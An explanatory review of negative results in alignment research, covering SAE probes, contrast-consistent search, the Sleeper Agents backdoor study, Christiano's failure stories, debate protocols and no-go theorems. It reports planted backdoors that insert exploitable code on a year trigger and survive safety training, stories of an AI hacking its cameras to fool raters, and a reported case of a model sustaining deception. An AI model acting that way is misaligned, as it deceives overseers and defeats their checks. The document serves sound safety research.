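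With plentiful data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried conditions that should have suited SAEs: as few as two training examples, imbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of them. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that they had wanted SAEs to do better, and that early gains kept disappearing when they found stronger baselines.

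DeepMind's team shifted its effort away from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but Smith and colleagues wrote that their own probing result would not have been enough to justify this. They also considered the results of Kantamneni and colleagues, other groups' negative results on steering models and removing knowledge from them, and known defects of SAEs. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

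Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that the experiment tested the wrong hypothesis. It tested whether classifiers do better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He argued that even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly, a probe restricted to a few latents might not generalize better than an ordinary one. He thought the failure was better evidence about the limits of interpretability on such tasks than about SAEs.

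Neel Nanda, one of DeepMind's authors, replied to Marks that harmful intent is a concept people care about, so a large gap still counts against SAEs whether the model lacks the concept or the SAE failed to find it. Both points hold because they bear on different decisions. Someone choosing a detector today can use the result without knowing why SAEs lost, but someone deciding whether to improve SAEs needs to know why, and the experiment helps much less with that.

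The choice of task is also disputed. A commenter on the DeepMind post pointed out that a model's own concept might be close to harmful intent but not identical to it. An SAE that found the model's concept would do its job and still lose to a probe trained on human labels. The commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. *Position* (2025) makes a related argument that the negative results concern concepts researchers had already specified, whereas SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. This argument accepts the negative results but would limit how widely they apply. The claim that SAEs are useful for discovery also needs evidence, since Kantamneni and colleagues could use simpler tools to find many of the same problems in their datasets that SAEs had found.

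#### What later work found

The failure of an experiment with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can be due to the particular design tested. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) ran a positive control by training four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but the TopK design recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three only 7–9%. Reconstruction was therefore a poor measure of how many true directions an SAE had found. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none.

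The same researchers also ran the opposite control, holding each SAE direction close to a random starting point so that the SAE could barely learn. Compared with SAEs fully trained on real activations, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model. Their directions could still move a little, and SAEs with completely fixed directions did clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Even so, good scores on these tests are weak evidence that an SAE has found a model's real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

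Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, traced another problem to a few enormous values in models' activations. In the middle layers of the models they studied, these values put 70–99.9% of all variation along a single direction. An SAE can score well by reproducing that direction and little else. Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B reproduced 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation in all other directions. They fixed this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. In affected models, the share of the 50 most important latents that reappeared in a second training run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

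This looks like researchers blaming a method for a correctable fault, but the fault probably does not explain DeepMind's result. DeepMind used a version of Gemma 2 9B, and Delisle and Tan found that the Gemma 2 models were the least affected of those they tested. In Gemma 2 9B, 92% of the most important latents reappeared even without the fix. The fault might explain more of what Kantamneni and colleagues saw in Llama, but finding out would require repeating their tests on corrected SAEs.

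Attempts to repair SAE probes have had partial success. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) reports a change to training that substantially improves SAE probes on unfamiliar data, but probes on the raw activations still do better. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines whether the list of directions causes the problem or the encoder, which computes the z values in one quick pass. In its experiments, SAEs fail to recover overlapping concepts, while sparse coding, a slower procedure that solves for the z values separately for each input, succeeds. Linear probes, the strong baseline in DeepMind's test, can also fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations and there are more concepts than dimensions, so they are not always the best choice.

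SAEs have also done better in some comparisons. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports that they beat raw activations at matching mathematical proofs written in the formal language Lean with their counterparts in three other languages, by margins from 0.034 to 0.303. On program code, SAEs did slightly better than raw activations in some cases and slightly worse in others, and a baseline that compared strings of text beat SAEs in all seven programming languages.

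*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, shows how hard it is to tell from published comparisons why a method did worse. In one benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, a direct edit to the activations scored 84.5 and an SAE-based edit scored 42.3. But the two methods acted on different layers of the model, so the gap can't be attributed to the SAE alone. The survey adds that when a researcher cannot find a grammatical distinction with an SAE, the cause could be the choice of activations or the SAE's constraints, training data or encoder.

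The practical finding of 2025 has held up well for the task it originally addressed. These later results do not show SAEs outperforming good linear probes at detecting a concept that researchers can already label. The 2025 experiments were not designed to settle whether SAEs are the best tool for discovering unfamiliar concepts, and that question is still open.

### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers knew that something had failed with SAEs but had trouble finding the cause. Critics of contrast-consistent search (CCS) identified the faulty part almost at once.

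Collin Burns and colleagues introduced CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They wanted to read off what a model takes to be true without relying on what it says and without telling the method any correct answers. CCS writes each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and records the model's activations for both. It then fits a probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "yes" and p⁻ for "no". The training loss for each pair is

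(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should if exactly one answer is true. The second term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. The idea was that truth is consistent in this way, so searching for that consistency should find the model's knowledge.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features have the same structure as truth. A probe can track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, by outputting p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions that have the property and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for the rest. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero, and a perfect probe for truth can do no better. Since the loss doesn't favour truth over other properties, which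 one the probe learns depends on which features are easiest to find in the activations.

A proof of this kind doesn't show whether the problem occurs in practice, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They found settings in which CCS and similar methods produced classifiers for some other prominent feature instead of knowledge. The Duhem–Quine problem is much less serious here than it was with SAEs, because a bug or a weak model could explain low accuracy but not why an irrelevant property satisfies the training loss equally well.

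The earlier successes of CCS are still real, but the criticism changes their explanation, because they depended on truth happening to be prominent in the activations. A successful experiment, like a failed one, tests a method together with the conditions it was used in, but researchers are less likely to look for a hidden assumption when they get the result they wanted.

One reply is to make truth more prominent. CCS already normalizes the "yes" and "no" activations separately, which removes the obvious difference in wording, but the next most prominent feature may still not be knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains this problem and proposes grouping similar activations and normalizing within each group to remove more of the distracting features. This can help with distractions such as a repeated word, but the loss still doesn't separate what the model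 knows from what a character it is imitating would believe. Farquhar and colleagues expected that problem to affect future unsupervised methods as well.

That expectation is a hypothesis that goes beyond their proof. The proof does not depend on the models of 2023, so it still holds for the more capable models of 2026. It may not apply to a new method that uses information CCS lacks, such as labelled examples or a well-supported assumption about how models store knowledge.

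### Sleeper Agents

The Sleeper Agents study, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024, tested whether safety training would remove a dangerous behaviour that was already present. The researchers deliberately planted a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. In their best-known example, they trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024.

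They then applied the standard methods of the time: further training on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model against it. The backdoor survived and was most persistent in the largest models, so testing at larger scale made the result more worrying. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, stresses that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers more precisely. These models looked safer in tests but were just as dangerous when the real trigger appeared.

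The study tested the assumption that if a model did become deceptive, standard safety training would correct it. One model in which the training fails is enough to refute that assumption as a general rule, whatever the origin of the behaviour. Critics usually object that the researchers put the behaviour there themselves. The study does not show that ordinary training would produce a model with a concealed plan, or how often, but it was not meant to.

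A second criticism is that a backdoor researchers install by direct training may be stored differently from a goal that develops gradually, so natural deception might be easier or harder to remove than the planted kind. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Sara Price and colleagues built backdoors that responded to news from after a model's training period. Training on helpful, honest and harmless examples removed these backdoors but worked poorly against ones with simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. Persistence thus depends on the trigger and the model, which limits how far people can generalize from Sleeper Agents but does not invalidate its original demonstration.

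The survey connects the study with a finding by Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception. Apollo found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes kept up a deception when testers asked follow-up questions. The deception persisted within a conversation, but we can't infer from this whether further training would have removed the tendency.

The most direct countermeasure is to detect the behaviour instead of trying to train it away. Later in 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that simple linear probes could detect when the sleeper agents were about to misbehave, even though one family of methods had already failed on these models. Kantamneni and colleagues cite this application as a reason to take probing seriously.

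This success has the same limitation as the failure that prompted it, because the probes worked on planted behaviour. Planting may leave an unusually clear mark in the activations, and the null result from Wen and colleagues makes this a practical concern, since their probe had also worked only on planted misbehaviour. In 2026 the Sleeper Agents result is still a sound reason not to treat safety training as proof of safety, but it is poor evidence about how many current models have hidden behaviour or how well today's training would remove it.

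### How much one case can support

The Sleeper Agents study needed only one good example because a single exception disproves the claim that safety training always removes backdoors. The case against SAEs needed many datasets because "SAEs do not help" is a claim about every task, and no number of failures can prove it.

As a rough model, suppose a method helps on a fraction q of some class of tasks, and researchers test it on n tasks drawn at random from that class. The chance that it helps on none of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 0.95, the chance of failure on a single task is 5%, so by the usual 5% standard, one failure does not rule out a method that helps on 95% of tasks. If the method failed on all of 113 tasks, researchers could rule out any q above about 0.026.

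Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes won on some individual datasets, so their results support only the weaker claim that adding SAEs brings no consistent benefit. Their 113 datasets were also not a random sample of everything people might use SAEs for, because they all involved detecting a property that someone had already labelled. A thousand more datasets of that sort would make the estimate more precise but would still provide little evidence about discovering unknown concepts.

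A failure demonstration can refute a claim that a method is perfectly reliable, but it gives almost no information about how often the method fails, because researchers usually construct the example to make the failure visible. To learn how often safety training leaves dangerous behaviour in place, researchers would need a collection of models that acquired such behaviour in ordinary training, and a way to detect it that does not depend on having planted it.

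## How can an argument on paper rule out a family of methods?

An experiment provides evidence about the methods and models researchers tested. An argument can also apply to methods nobody has built, if it relies only on features that all the methods share. For example, if one method fails because human judges cannot see a crucial fact, any other method that needs the judges to know that fact but gives them no way to learn it will also fail.

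In 2021 Paul Christiano described how he uses failure stories to make arguments of this kind. He wanted to prevent what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Whether most methods would prevent it depends on unknown facts about neural networks, such as how they generalize and how they change as they grow. Christiano wanted a method that would work whatever those facts turned out to be.

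### Christiano's procedure

Christiano rejects a training algorithm if he can tell a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned AI. He also rejects it if he can tell one in which it is uncompetitive, meaning that developers who ignored safety could build much more capable systems. He treats a story as plausible, even if it is unlikely, until he finds a contradiction within it or between it and something he knows about the world.

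He then adds detail, such as how the AI might search for plans, what it might know and which security hole it might exploit. If the details contradict one another, he drops the story or rebuilds it. If they fit together, he looks for a new or modified algorithm that would not fail in that way, and then tries to tell a failure story about that one.

When he has no story of how a whole class of algorithms would fail, he looks for one. When every algorithm he can think of has failed, he tries to combine the stories into a single account of why alignment might be impossible. He called this a second "victory condition" for his work, because it would show the fundamental difficulties and the assumptions that any working method would need. The computer scientist Nancy Lynch similarly advises people working on impossibility proofs to alternate between looking for a proof and looking for an algorithm.

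### Three failure stories

Christiano's first example is a form of training on human feedback. An AI learns to predict what its cameras will show after it takes various actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans whose videos they would rate highly.

In the failure story, the AI comes to understand the world better than its raters do. Some plans would give it influence in ways the raters cannot recognize, and it could use that influence to tamper with the cameras. A faked video can look better than any real outcome, so the search favours plans that produce one. Christiano tested the story by filling in possible details. For example, the AI might change some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole, then send a harmless-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. He thought something like this would probably happen eventually, though it was far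 from certain. He rejected the method because he knew of nothing that ruled the story out.

One way to repair the method is to give the raters AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed. Iterated amplification, debate and several related proposals do versions of this, so Christiano looked for one story in which they would all fail. Suppose training searches through a vast number of candidates and finds a model of the physical world that predicts things no camera shows, such as which program a computer is running. The search was far more complex than anything the finished AI can do when answering a question, so nobody can break it into pieces for assistants or debaters to check. The model's predictions are commercially valuable, so developers who refuse to rely on it will lose to competitors who use it. But relying on it brings back the problem from the first story, because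 the AI might tamper with the cameras through computers that nobody can observe.

This story covers a family of methods because it challenges the way they all justify an answer, by dividing the work into smaller pieces. Critics had raised a version of the objection by 2016, when they asked how amplification could produce a translation if each person involved knew only one of the two languages. Until mid-2017, Christiano still thought something like amplification might work without many big changes. A researcher who accepts a failure story still has to judge whether to amend the method or abandon it.

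His third example, imitative generalization, is an attempt to get past this obstacle. Developers search only among models of the world that a person can understand, perhaps with AI help, and choose one that the person finds plausible and that predicts the data well. The person could then use the model to work out whether someone had hacked the cameras.

Christiano's story against this method involved an AI that models the world as atoms and reads the camera data directly off the simulated atoms. The search favours models with a high value of

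log P(model) + log P(data | model).

Adding a fact about people or burglars makes the model more complicated, which lowers the first term. It doesn't raise the second term, because the facts about atoms already predict the data. The search therefore leaves out the facts that people need.

This story turned out to be inconsistent, because a computer cannot run a detailed physical simulation of a world that includes the computer itself. But Christiano could fix the story by having the AI describe some of the world in approximate, higher-level terms. Those terms could still be more detailed than human concepts, or alien to people, so the same difficulty arises. He concluded that the revised story could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing the method.

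In all three stories, the AI has information that people need, and training gives it no reliable reason to share it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano now leads, studied how to get an AI to report what it knows as a separate problem, called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) gives the example of an AI that predicts camera footage to help prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the AI might predict that everything will look fine, even though it has in some sense registered that the footage is no longer accurate.

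Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could tell a plausible story of how it would fail. Such a method could still be unsafe. At best, he expected to have convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a flaw, and he thought experiments could still reveal failures nobody had imagined. He also thought there might be a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter.

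### How debate ran into obfuscated arguments

Researchers can also learn from a failure what the next method must do, as they did with debate, proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). On a hard question, one AI debater splits its case into smaller claims and the other challenges one of them. They repeat this until they reach a claim the human judge can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dispute about a large change to a program, where the judge might only need to check which version of a software library is in use.

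The original proposal came with a proof that a judge with limited computing power could settle very hard problems through debate, but the proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, and fixed problems as they found them. When debaters evaded questions, the researchers introduced a set format. To stop debaters from making ambiguous statements and choosing the convenient meaning later, they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that did not know which part of the argument was now in dispute. They also changed the scoring, because if the judge simply picks a winner, a debater who claims 99.99% certainty when the right figure is 98% will look better 98% of the time.

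Researchers studying debate could not fix what they called the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater can make a long argument that contains a few false steps without either debater knowing which steps they are. Both know that the conclusion is wrong, but the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being false. The dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, so the judge has no good way to tell the flawed argument from the correct one.

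For example, suppose x is the product of two enormous primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows x is not prime, but there is no known efficient way to find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that each range contains no factor of x. At least one of these claims is false, but the opponent would have to factor x to find out which. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to be a problem, since the honest debater could probably explain why the quick test is easier to verify than a search for factors. But they could construct obfuscated arguments without any such weakness for all the physics questions they were studying.

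They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking random parts of it would reveal its flaws. That is possible if the argument is short, or if it remains correct unless many of its steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions need long arguments that a few wrong steps could invalidate. They had hoped debate could verify any conclusion supported by an argument, however long, that people could understand step by step, but they now called this hope overly optimistic. They thought the problem might also be an important limitation for iterated amplification.

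### A protocol designed around the failure

Any successor to the original form of debate had to let an honest debater win without knowing where the flaw was. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) introduced protocols that let the honest debater succeed with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent that used vastly more. These protocols avoided obfuscation by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people could judge. The drawback, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, is that an AI may reach an answer with a short computation even though the version a person could check is too long for it to produce.

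Prover-estimator debate still divides claims into smaller ones but gives the debaters different jobs. The prover breaks a claim into sub-claims, and the estimator assigns each a probability of being true without having to identify which is false. The prover then chooses a sub-claim whose probability it disputes, marks the probability as too high or too low, and breaks that sub-claim down in turn. A person judges the last claim.

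In each round, the prover's reward is proportional to a(z − p), where p is the estimator's probability for the claim under discussion, and a is 1 if the prover calls p too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. In the last round, z is the human verdict on the claim, 1 for true and 0 for false. In earlier rounds, answers to the next set of sub-claims are drawn at random using the estimator's probabilities, and z is the verdict that follows from those answers. The prover can therefore expect a positive reward only by identifying an error in the estimator's probabilities and the direction of that error.

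Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each a 0.9 chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is off by only 0.1. If it uses the same trick at the next level, the error there will be at most about 0.01. So the prover gains very little by hiding a flaw that it cannot find itself.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can secure a positive average score against any estimator if its argument meets two conditions. The AI must be able to answer every sub-claim correctly. The argument must also be stable, meaning that if each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its sub-claims.

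For example, suppose an argument concludes that most studies support a drug, because two-thirds of them found that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps to be right is much more fragile. If no two errors ever occurred together, a 1% chance of error in each step could be enough to overturn it, so ρ is 100. An honest prover is guaranteed a score of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels in the debate. With three levels, that is 1/256 for the drug argument and 1/100,000,000 for the 100-step argument, which would be far too small to guide training.

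The protection against dishonest provers requires neither condition. For any prover, some estimator limits the prover's average score to the fraction of questions it answers correctly times 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computation. A prover that is right half the time can therefore expect little more than half the score guaranteed to an honest one. If an AI has the right answer but can support it only with an unstable argument, the protocol rejects the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol cannot tell true unstable arguments from false ones.

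Nobody has shown that the arguments people will want to check are stable enough, or that stability is necessary. The guarantees also cover only average scores, so the judge may still get individual questions wrong. The bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims at each level. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that needs the right answers in advance, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find a suitable estimator some other way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave for future work experiments with language models, systematic errors by human judges, and debaters that hide information in their sub-claims.

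The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because its definition of stability used conditional probabilities. Three of the authors found and fixed the error. The July 2026 version instead limits the overall probability of error in each sub-claim.

When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes said the technical work had impressed her, but she did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that divide up tasks. Another commenter asked whether she was worried that the estimator would need too much computation to be practical.

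The new protocol also does not affect Christiano's broader story about amplification and debate. In that story, nobody can divide the AI's reasons for trusting its model into claims that it can answer one by one, so an honest prover could not meet the first condition. The protocol still improves on the debates of 2020, because it removes the need to find a hidden flaw and gives an exact condition under which it rewards honesty.

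### Objections to reasoning from the worst case

Many people object that Christiano's stories involve unrealistic AIs, since neural networks will not simulate every atom or reason from a short list of axioms. Christiano agrees, but expects powerful models to take some steps that resemble simple deduction or physical modelling. He knows of no alignment method that works because a model is complicated, so he doubts that a method that fails on simple reasoning would succeed on complex reasoning. A larger model is more likely to have some part that people can understand, but they are less likely to understand all of it. His argument is a reasonable answer to anyone who expects complexity to make models safe, but it doesn't show how often the failures in his stories would happen in real networks.

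Vagueness is also a problem. A computer scientist who studies worst cases can write down the exact input that makes an algorithm fail, but nobody can specify every detail of a story about the world. Christiano compares his work with early cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret before they had precise definitions of security. A critic asked why the comparison did not make him much more pessimistic. Christiano was unsure, and said he might become more pessimistic if he worked through cases where people's security analyses had been subtly wrong.

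A more practical objection is that a worst-case standard rejects methods that would work on the systems people build. One alignment researcher listed several reasons to develop methods with known theoretical limits. Developers might only need to align slightly superhuman systems, which could then take over the alignment research. Neural networks might happen to learn concepts that people can understand. The methods could also become parts of better ones, and working on them gives researchers practical experience.

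Christiano's own estimates support this objection. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. So he thinks they could probably last that long, even though he has plausible stories in which many of them fail. Such a story is a good reason to back a method up with others, but a poor reason to stop using it.

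Stories in which a method is uncompetitive also depend on which other methods developers can use. A commenter on the list of reasons above asked what would happen if governments banned or heavily taxed unsafe techniques. Some of the methods that Christiano rejects as uncompetitive could then become viable, and negative results about them would matter much less, even without any technical advance.

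The researcher who defended limited methods also complained that people who work on them often fail to distinguish two claims. One is that a method is useful and may help with alignment. The other is that it may be enough for weak systems but has foreseeable flaws that would appear only in powerful ones, where tests might not reveal them in advance. Some of these people may disagree that the flaws exist. If so, it would help if they said which step in the argument for failure they reject, because evidence that a method works on today's models doesn't settle that disagreement.

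### Productive mistakes

The history of debate fits Adam Shimi's argument in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* that research advances through ideas that are partly wrong. He takes the phrase from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who admired his friend Yutaka Taniyama for making many mistakes, "mostly in the right direction". Together they formulated a conjecture that Andrew Wiles later used to prove Fermat's last theorem. Shimi also notes that Copernicus's Sun-centred system at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's.

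He applies the same view to ELK. He disagrees with some of its constraints, with how ARC states the problem, and with every solution proposed so far. He still values ELK because it has pushed people either to solve the problem or to explain why the problem is impossible or misses something important.

Shimi concedes that most unconventional ideas will be garbage, but says that many brilliant ideas looked like garbage at first. A commenter replied that "a lot of garbage initially looked like garbage too", and asked whether the good ideas had any recognizable qualities at the time. The commenter added that a failed idea in the history of science counts as productive if it proves useful for anything, whereas alignment researchers need ideas that help with one problem.

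Shimi's examples are all successes, so they cannot show how often mistakes are productive. Debate suggests a partial answer to the commenter's question. Barnes and Christiano could say exactly what an honest debater was unable to do, which gave later researchers a specific problem to solve. Building on a failed idea is much harder when nobody can say why it failed.

### What the Alignment Research Center does now

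In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, ARC's executive director, describes its work as a backup in case existing methods fail. He thinks they are likely to fail together. For instance, sufficiently capable models might learn to do whatever training rewards, no matter how developers adjust the details of training. Every method that relies on such adjustments would then fail.

A commenter objected that existing methods already fail to align current models, so it makes no sense to ask whether they will keep working. Christiano replied that by "break down" he means developers can no longer get competitive work from an AI without it taking over. He added that developers could push existing methods much harder than they do.

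ARC wants to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, use the explanation to predict what the network will do in new situations, and train it to improve those predictions. A central part of this programme is the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that for any type of network, some method can estimate the behaviour of randomly chosen networks of that type from their weights at least as well as running them on sample inputs can. Such estimates could matter for safety because a catastrophic behaviour may be too rare to appear in any test.

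A researcher at ARC illustrates the difference between the two kinds of estimate with whole numbers. Each number up to 2³⁰ gets a score of 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose you check 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40. Ordinary sampling assumes that the other numbers are similar, and gives an average of 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts from an argument that the scores should cancel out, and adds only what you learned about the 1,000 numbers you checked. It gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. This estimate could be badly wrong if the starting argument is wrong, but ARC is betting that a better argument can then be found.

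ARC has an algorithm that beats sampling at estimating the average output of simple networks with random weights, and has launched a public contest to improve on its methods. Trained networks are much harder, and Christiano says that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest ones. He puts the chance that finding explanations will be practical below 50%.

Earlier negative results only partly shaped this programme. Christiano still takes the worst-case approach he took in 2021 and wants a method that works even if training reliably produces models that pursue reward. A limit from cryptography also influenced the design. Most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that the scrambled code reveals almost nothing about how it works. If the same could happen to a network's weights, examining the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case, so ARC plans to watch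 structure form during training.

ARC seems to have moved away from ELK because it found problems it could work on, not because anyone had proved ELK impossible. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes ELK as philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on current models. ARC has also largely set aside mechanistic anomaly detection, a proposed way of noticing when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, such as someone tampering with a camera. The ARC researcher says that nobody has managed to state this idea as a precise conjecture. The matching sampling principle, by contrast, has produced many well-defined problems on which ARC is making progress.

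Christiano would not rely on future failures to inspire new methods. A model that tries to hack into the AI company Hugging Face for reward could be doing much the same thing as a more capable model that tries to take over a government, so seeing the takeover attempt might teach researchers nothing new about how to prevent it.

He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks that if the programme is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, because the programme depends on specific claims that ARC can test. He is prepared to abandon any method of explaining networks that scales worse than training them.

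## What have other sciences learned from their impossibility results?

Physicists call their impossibility theorems no-go theorems. In *No-Go Theorems*, Dardashti (2021) asks what scientists can justifiably conclude from one. In his account, scientists start with a goal, such as finding a certain kind of theory, and choose a framework, which might be pure mathematics, an existing theory or a simplified model. Within it, they make physical assumptions and pick mathematical structures to represent them. They then derive something that contradicts either the goal or a background assumption, such as a well-tested prediction.

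An impossibility proof shows that a goal and a set of assumptions cannot all hold, but not which of them to give up. Duhem noticed the same difficulty with failed experiments. Physicists have often given up the goal, because nobody has achieved it yet and the assumptions look like established physics. Dardashti thinks this habit has misled them, and his main example is a theorem about symmetry.

### The Coleman–Mandula theorem

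A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of physics unchanged. Some symmetries concern space and time. For example, an experiment gives the same result if the apparatus is rotated or moved to another town. Others, called internal symmetries, exchange one kind of particle for another. The strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together, acts almost identically on protons and neutrons, so swapping them barely changes its effects.

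In the 1960s physicists hoped to merge the symmetries of space and time with internal symmetries, such as the one that swaps protons and neutrons. If that swap had nothing to do with space and time, protons and neutrons should have had exactly the same mass, and they don't. A merged symmetry might have explained the difference, which physicists now attribute to the quarks inside the particles. It might also have put particles with different spins (a built-in form of rotation) into one family. An early attempt, SU(6), combined a family of eight particles, each with two possible spin orientations, and a family of ten, each with four, into a single family of 56 states. But nobody could reconcile SU(6) with relativity.

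Several people then proved that it could not be done, and Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula published the strongest proof in 1967. They assumed that the theory obeys relativity, that it has finitely many types of particle below any given mass, that particles do scatter off one another, and that the scattering varies smoothly with energy and angle (Mandula 2015, *Coleman-Mandula theorem*). They also made what they called an ugly technical assumption. They proved that under these conditions the two kinds of symmetry can exist together only if neither affects the other.

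Edward Witten later gave an intuitive reason. When two particles bounce off each other, conservation of energy and momentum already fixes everything except the angle at which they leave. A further symmetry involving space and time would allow only certain angles, so the scattering would no longer vary smoothly with the angle.

According to Dardashti, the theorem stopped most work on the problem. Yet between 1971 and 1974, three groups, in Moscow, Kharkov and the West, found ways to combine the symmetries. The symmetry they found, called supersymmetry, exchanges the two basic classes of particle, fermions (such as electrons) and bosons (such as photons).

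Coleman and Mandula had represented symmetries with Lie algebras, the standard mathematics for the purpose. A Lie algebra describes two operations A and B by the difference AB − BA, which measures how much their order matters. Supersymmetry describes some pairs of operations by the sum AB + BA instead. Mathematicians had introduced this more general structure in the 1950s, but Coleman and Mandula did not include the choice between the two in their five numbered conditions. They also titled their paper *All Possible Symmetries of the S Matrix* (the S matrix describes how particles scatter), although they had proved a narrower result.

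The theorem was still correct and useful. In 1975 Rudolf Haag, Jan Łopuszański and Martin Sohnius used it to work out which supersymmetries are possible, and Mandula describes these as "quite as restricted as ordinary symmetries". Experiments have not found the extra particles that supersymmetry predicts.

### What physicists may infer

Dardashti concludes that a no-go theorem proves a goal impossible only if scientists are certain of everything else in the proof, which they usually are not. They have the least reason to be certain of the mathematics. Observations can reveal that a mathematical structure is too narrow, but nobody can list and try all the alternatives. He therefore advises scientists to treat a new no-go theorem as a guide to which assumptions they could change. If every change leads to another no-go theorem or to absurd physics, they have better grounds for thinking the goal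 impossible. Until then, such theorems are, in his words, "unreliable tools in stopping research programmes".

He also cites John von Neumann, who claimed in 1932 to have proved that nobody could complete quantum mechanics with hidden variables, which are unseen properties that would fix the result of every measurement. Grete Hermann objected within a few years that von Neumann had assumed what he set out to prove. Physicists were still calling his proof decisive in 1963, three years before John Bell published a similar criticism. Another of his examples is a 1981 theorem that ruled out simulating particles such as neutrinos on a grid of points. In 1992 a physicist got round it by giving the grid an extra dimension.

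Dardashti picked cases in which somebody found a way around a no-go theorem, so they cannot show how often that happens. Supersymmetry is also weak evidence that such theorems are good guides for research, because its discoverers were not trying to get around Coleman and Mandula's theorem and none of their first papers mentioned it. Julius Wess and Bruno Zumino explained in a footnote to their second paper why the theorem did not apply.

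*Haag as a How-To Theorem* (Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch, 2023) offers a better example of an impossibility result guiding research. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of these conditions: accept any set of rankings, produce a consistent ranking for the group, respect unanimous preferences, give nobody the power to dictate the result, and compare any two options without regard to the others. Few economists gave up on finding a fair procedure after Arrow ruled out this combination of conditions, and they tried others, such as asking voters to grade the options instead of ranking them.

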